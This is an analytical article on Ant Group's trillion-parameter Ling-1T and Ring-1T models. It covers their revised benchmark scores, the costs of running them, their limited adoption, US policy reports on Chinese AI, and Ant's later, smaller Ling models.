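Artificial Analysis' version history lists no change to either test between those two dates, and the corrections to AA-LCR's answer key came later, in September 2026. The revision therefore seems to come from the runs of Ring-1T, not the tests.

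Ring-1T's score of zero on AA-LCR should have looked suspicious from the start, since a model built on the same base had answered a third of the questions. Artificial Analysis lists Ring-1T's context window as 128K tokens, the minimum needed to score on the test, so the window's length does not appear to explain the zero. Artificial Analysis's current rules also say that it withholds results affected by persistent connection failures. The cause of the zero remains unknown.

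The revision is also a reason for caution about Ring-1T's other low scores. Its results on AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench were the same in June as in November. Artificial Analysis may have repeated those tests and got the same numbers, or it may never have repeated them. By then it had less reason to rerun AIME and LiveCodeBench, because it had dropped both from the index.

A third revision raised Ring-1T's score on Terminal-Bench Hard from 6.4% to 6.8% and Ling-1T's from 9.9% to 11%, but only because the test had fewer tasks. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis had cut it to 44 tasks because some of the originals relied on outside software or services that caused problems. The old scores are consistent with 47 tasks, and the new ones with the same number of successes (nine for Ring-1T and 14 for Ling-1T) in fewer attempts.

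### What the new index did to Ant's models

Version 4.0 of the index, released in January 2026, removed AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat described them as staples that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, and Ant had reported all three. The Batch's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* explains that the best models had largely mastered the three tests, which left little room to tell those models apart. It adds that contamination, or developers tuning their models to particular tests, may have helped to push the scores up. (The newsletter discloses that Andrew Ng has an investment in Artificial Analysis.)

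The replacements measure different skills. GDPval-AA tests how well models produce documents, spreadsheets and other office work, and AA-Omniscience deducts points for confident wrong answers. CritPt consists of unpublished, research-level physics problems. The new index also gives agents, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each, whereas the old one weighted every test equally.

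Every model's score fell. The top score went from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. Ant's models had drawn a larger share of their points from the three discarded tests than the leaders had. Those tests supplied 23 of Ring-1T's 48 points (on the revised scores) and 22 of Ling-1T's 45, almost half in each case. Three tests out of ten could supply at most 30 points, or 41% of a score of 73.

Ring-1T's score was 22.8 in June 2026, when version 4.0 was still in use. That was less than half its old score, while the top score had fallen to about two-thirds of its earlier level. When version 4.0 came out, the best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-4.7, with a score of 42.

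The coding part of the index shows that little of this had to do with the model itself. Ring-1T's coding score fell from 35.8 to 16.8, although its results on the two coding tests that remained in the index had hardly changed. The old figure was the average of LiveCodeBench (contest programming), Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode (scientific programming), and Ring-1T's 64.3% on LiveCodeBench had raised it. The new figure matches an average that leaves out LiveCodeBench and counts Terminal-Bench Hard, Ring-1T's weakest test, twice as much as SciCode.

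The index has kept changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that version 4.1 would replace both agentic tests with harder ones. By version 5.0, in October, none of the ten tests from the previous autumn remained in its original form. Opper now shows an index score of 9.2 for Ling-1T, labelled only "previous version". Nothing indicates that this score and Ring-1T's 22.8 come from the same version, so the large gap between them may not reflect a real difference between the models.

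## Who used the models, and what did they signal about Chinese AI?

Ant quickly built trillion-parameter models, but there is little sign that many people outside the company used them. Ling-1T had 2,434 downloads on Hugging Face in one month of mid-2026. The Chinese models that American companies are known to run come mostly from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Ant has since put much of its effort into smaller models.

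### What it takes to run Ling-1T

At 16 bits (two bytes) each, a trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes. At 8 bits, they take up half that. A common data-centre graphics card in 2025 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the parameters alone takes 25 cards at 16 bits or 13 at 8 bits. Ant's sample set-up of 32 such cards would leave about 560 gigabytes free at 16 bits, some of which the model needs as working memory for users' conversations.

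Volunteers often compress open models to about 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of accuracy. That would shrink Ling-1T to 500 gigabytes, which fits in one eight-card server but not in most home computers. Ant later published a compressed set-up for Ling-3.1-flash, a 2026 model with about 560 billion parameters. TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026) reports that it cut the weights from about 534 to 292 gigabytes and the number of cards from eight to four. The smaller size works out at just over 4 bits per parameter.

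Most developers would find it cheaper to pay by the token than to run the model themselves. Ant directed them to ZenMux, a service that sells access to Ling-1T. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Ling-2.6-1T* lists Ling-2.6-1T, a 2026 successor of the same size, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At that price, a 4,000-token answer to a contest problem would cost one cent. Renting 32 cards at, say, $2 an hour each would cost $1,536 a day, the price of about 614 million output tokens. Running the weights therefore suits organisations with very heavy use, or with data that they can't send to anyone else. Ling-2.6-1T's output price was still above the median for non-thinking open models of similar size, which was $1.59.

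The MIT licence allows either choice. Ant did not release everything needed to rebuild the models. This was still true of the 2.5 versions, for which the European Open Source AI Index found fine-tuning datasets but no pretraining data or training code. Richard Bian, who leads product and growth for the Ling team, said it "makes perfect sense" to call such models open-weight and not open-source. He was speaking in late 2025 to Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, for Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

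Ant went further in August 2026, releasing six checkpoints (saved states of a model) from successive stages of training for two smaller models, according to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026). An outsider could run an exam on each checkpoint and see at which stage the score jumped. That would narrow down when any contamination had entered, which nobody outside Ant could do for Ling-1T.

### What people who tried it reported

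There are few published hands-on tests of Ling-1T, and they give little detail. The technology site Geeky Gadgets summarised one by the video channel Prompt Engineering. In that test, Ling-1T made detailed 3D visualisations, drafted websites and revised them on request, and handled most complex reasoning but made mistakes on more nuanced problems. The summary gives no prompts, scores or side-by-side results. It also calls Ling-1T's context window of 128,000 tokens record-breaking, although Gemini 2.5 Pro could already take about a million. It credits Ant with the "Quen" models, which are presumably Alibaba's Qwen.

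The good results in building websites are at least plausible, because Ant trained for them. During reinforcement learning, Inclusion AI rewarded code for how its output looked as well as for working correctly, and it says that Ling-1T produced the charts on the model's download page.

Discussion of the later models can look livelier than it was. PulseAugur's *Ling-2.6-1T model sparks debate on parameter count vs. performance* is an AI-generated summary of a single Reddit post. The poster, Top_Training5738, asked what would justify the model's size: better output per token, practical local hosting or reliable handling of long documents. The question is reasonable given how much hardware the model needs, but the poster did not report testing it.

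Lambert was more enthusiastic, telling Ant's team that he and his colleagues had realised with the Ling 2.0 series that this was a "real deal" model. Interconnects also included Ling-1T among its picks in its October 2025 round-up. Lambert builds open models himself, but this praise is not a documented test.

### How much use can be measured

The 2,434 downloads, about 80 a day, come from a July 2026 snapshot of Ling-1T's page and cover the preceding month. By then the model was nine months old and had two successors, so the figure is weak evidence of demand at launch. Overall demand for Chinese models was strong. Their share of Hugging Face downloads had reached 41% by then, according to *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 中财网.

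Download counts are a poor measure of use. They miss people who reach a model through an API, and people in mainland China who follow Ant's advice to download from ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face. They can also overstate use, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. Above all, one download can serve a whole company. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models, so Alibaba's revenue would not reflect this use either.

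Hosting is better evidence of use, because a company has to commit expensive hardware to each model it offers. Artificial Analysis lists only one API provider for Ling-2.6-1T. In September 2026, no provider on Hugging Face offered inclusionAI's finance model, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, which was one of only eight fine-tuned versions of its base model on the site. Both are later models, so they don't show how many people used Ling-1T in 2025, but neither shows signs of a large developer following.

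Rival Chinese developers have well-known customers. DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said in July 2026 that a new tool for ordering through AI agents would use a Moonshot model. The coding company Cursor had built an agent on Moonshot's Kimi, and the start-up Lindy had replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek V4. Ant might have less visible users. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, and Ling could be among them. Ant's own businesses, which include payments and health services, may well be the biggest users. Bian said that exploratory products inside the company already ran on its models.

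### Why another open model struggles for attention

Bian told Lambert that promoting a model had become intrinsically difficult. People notice that it's open, Chinese and big, then remember that "there are so many open models from China" and ask what they can do with it. By then, Lambert had ranked 19 open Chinese labs. Services that offer many models through one connection also let developers try a new model and drop it with very little effort.

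Ant's answer was a month-old "Model as Product" team, which would look for uses in which the models were unusually good. Bian, a product lead at Ant, admitted that existing evaluations were not good enough to identify these uses, even though the company had just launched two models on the strength of their benchmark scores.

Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot and DeepSeek faced the same competition and still won customers. The examples above suggest that Ant's models also had the wrong strengths. DoorDash and Cursor wanted models for agents, the area where Ant's 2025 models were weakest. A lead in contest mathematics was little help to a company that needed software to place an order or edit a codebase.

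### A trillion parameters in eight months

Lambert was most impressed by how quickly InclusionAI had progressed. The lab began its effort in February 2025, released its first large Ling model in April and had a trillion-parameter model by the autumn. He considered benchmark scores only "the first step to building meaningful adoption", so he was praising the lab's progress without predicting that people would use the models.

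The project took eight months, but it drew on expertise Ant already had. Ant had released a language model in 2023, and it formed the new group partly from existing research and financial-model teams. Ziqi Liu, one of the technical leads in the interview, had been at Ant for about eight years. Bian said DeepSeek had inspired the whole initiative, and Liu said the team had drawn on published work by DeepSeek and OpenAI on how performance grows with computation.

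The team borrowed the idea for its 8-bit training from DeepSeek, but needed substantial engineering to make it faster at this scale. Doing arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16 should be faster, but the engineer Chen Liang said DeepSeek's published recipe sometimes ran slower than 16-bit training. Only the large matrix multiplications used 8-bit numbers, so the system kept converting values back and forth, which used up the time saved. The team merged one of these conversions with a neighbouring calculation. It also had to rescale some values inside the attention mechanism, because small numbers were rounding to zero and errors grew from layer to layer. Inclusion AI reports that 8-bit training was more than 15% faster overall after these changes.

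Lambert was cooler about Chinese labs in 2026, after touring several of them. He told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that they were "fast-following", meaning that they see that something works, then try to make a better or cheaper version. He did not expect them to invent new kinds of model as often as OpenAI had, though he called his contrast between China and the US an oversimplification. His description of Chinese labs in general fits Ant. Ling-1T came out three months after Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Ling-3.0-tiny, released in August 2026, combines an attention design from Moonshot with one from DeepSeek, according to 智东西's *刚刚，蚂蚁站在Kimi肩膀上开源了一款新模型* (2026), whose title describes Ant as standing on Kimi's shoulders.

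VentureBeat framed the 2025 release as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. That framing doesn't explain why a company in Ant's position would give its models away. Bian compared AI to poker, in which the player with the most chips can hide their cards, while a latecomer does better by being open and learning from others. Lambert gave a more commercial explanation, that Western companies are unlikely to pay Chinese labs for their services, so releasing open models is the labs' only way to win users in the West.

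Two US House committees see a state strategy instead. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that Beijing is using open models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Both accounts could be true, since a government can encourage what companies have their own reasons to do. The committees also attribute much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. This accusation is against major Chinese developers in general and isn't evidence about how Ant trained Ling-1T.

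### What Ant released next

Ant kept up the pace in 2026, but its newer models are smaller:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-1T | October 2025 | 1 trillion | 51 billion | 1,000 GB |
| Ling-2.6-1T | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 63 billion | 1,000 GB |
| Ling-3.0-flash | July 2026 | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 124 GB |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | August 2026 | 7.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 8 GB |
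| Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 (weights) | 560 billion | 25 billion | 560 GB |
| Ling-3.2-air | November 2026 | 124 billion | 5.5 billion | 124 GB |

Ant released the first successors to Ling-1T and Ring-1T in February 2026, and again promoted a mathematics result. It claimed that Ring-2.5-1T scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to BriefGlance's *Ant Group Unveils Next-Gen AI Models*. That is exactly the gold-medal threshold and seven points more than Ant had claimed for Ring-1T. But the six problems were the same ones Ring-1T had attempted and were by then seven months old, so a new exam would have been better evidence of progress.

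Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, estimates Ling-2.6-1T's Intelligence Index at 17, against a median of 12 for open, non-thinking models of similar size. That is a good result for this class, which excludes the thinking models that usually score higher. Artificial Analysis now marks the model as obsolete and suggests Ling-3.0-flash instead, which has an eighth as many parameters.

Ant's researchers still found that size helped. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked solutions written by people. The first round of training made its answers very long. The team then sampled several answers to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, cut the redundant steps and retrained the original base model on the results. A second round gave each answer equal weight, so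 long answers no longer influenced training more than short ones. A third taught the model to reason at different depths for easy and hard problems.

The trillion-parameter model learned more from each example than a 104-billion-parameter one and reached a higher ceiling. Few groups can afford to run this experiment, so the paper does more than follow other labs' work, though it builds on ideas from DeepSeek and MiniMax. Two model sizes are limited evidence for a general law.

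The same month, Ant launched Ling-3.0-flash, which Ant Group (2026) said matched or beat leading models two to three times its size. Ant probably went smaller because most users care more about whether they can afford to run a model than about its maximum capability. The even smaller Ling-3.0-tiny runs on a MacBook, using a peak of 8.34 gibibytes of memory with a fairly short context. It scored 25 on that August's version of the Intelligence Index, one point below Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

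By autumn, Ant's own API offered no trillion-parameter model. Artificial Analysis' *InclusionAI* lists three models on the API, all from the Ling 3 series. It omits Ling-3.2-flash, a 560-billion-parameter model with support for images and video that Ant added on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026).

Ant also changed what it measures, and its figures for Ling-3.2-air are mostly about agents and office work. IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026) compares the model with Ant's own Ling-3.0-flash-VL, released 11 weeks earlier. Scores rose from 26.40 to 58.28 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, and from 15.7% to 61% on AutomationBench-AA, which tests multi-step business workflows. The rating on AA-Briefcase, a test of professional work, rose by 353 points. Under the usual Elo formula, the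 new model would win about 88% of direct comparisons with the older one. It still failed 84% of the tasks on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over professional documents.

Ant again reported these scores itself, and it included no rival models for comparison. But AutomationBench-AA, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf are all part of Artificial Analysis' current index, so outsiders can check the scores directly, which they could not do with most of Ring-1T's headline scores. If the new scores hold up, Ant has made large gains in the area where its 2025 models did worst.

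### Ant's place by late 2026

Ant rarely appears when American officials and analysts discuss Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which announced the two House committees' investigation in April 2026, gives DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples. The November report has an annex on Zhipu, but none of its headings mentions Ant. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists the report's case studies as Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, which used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

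In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) examined the risks from Chinese AI and argued that the systems' capabilities matter more than how far they trail American ones. It assessed seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Ant's absence suggests that a year of frequent releases had not made it one of the Chinese developers that Americans watch most closely. It doesn't show that Ant's models are worse, because such lists reflect popularity in America and security concerns as well as technical quality.
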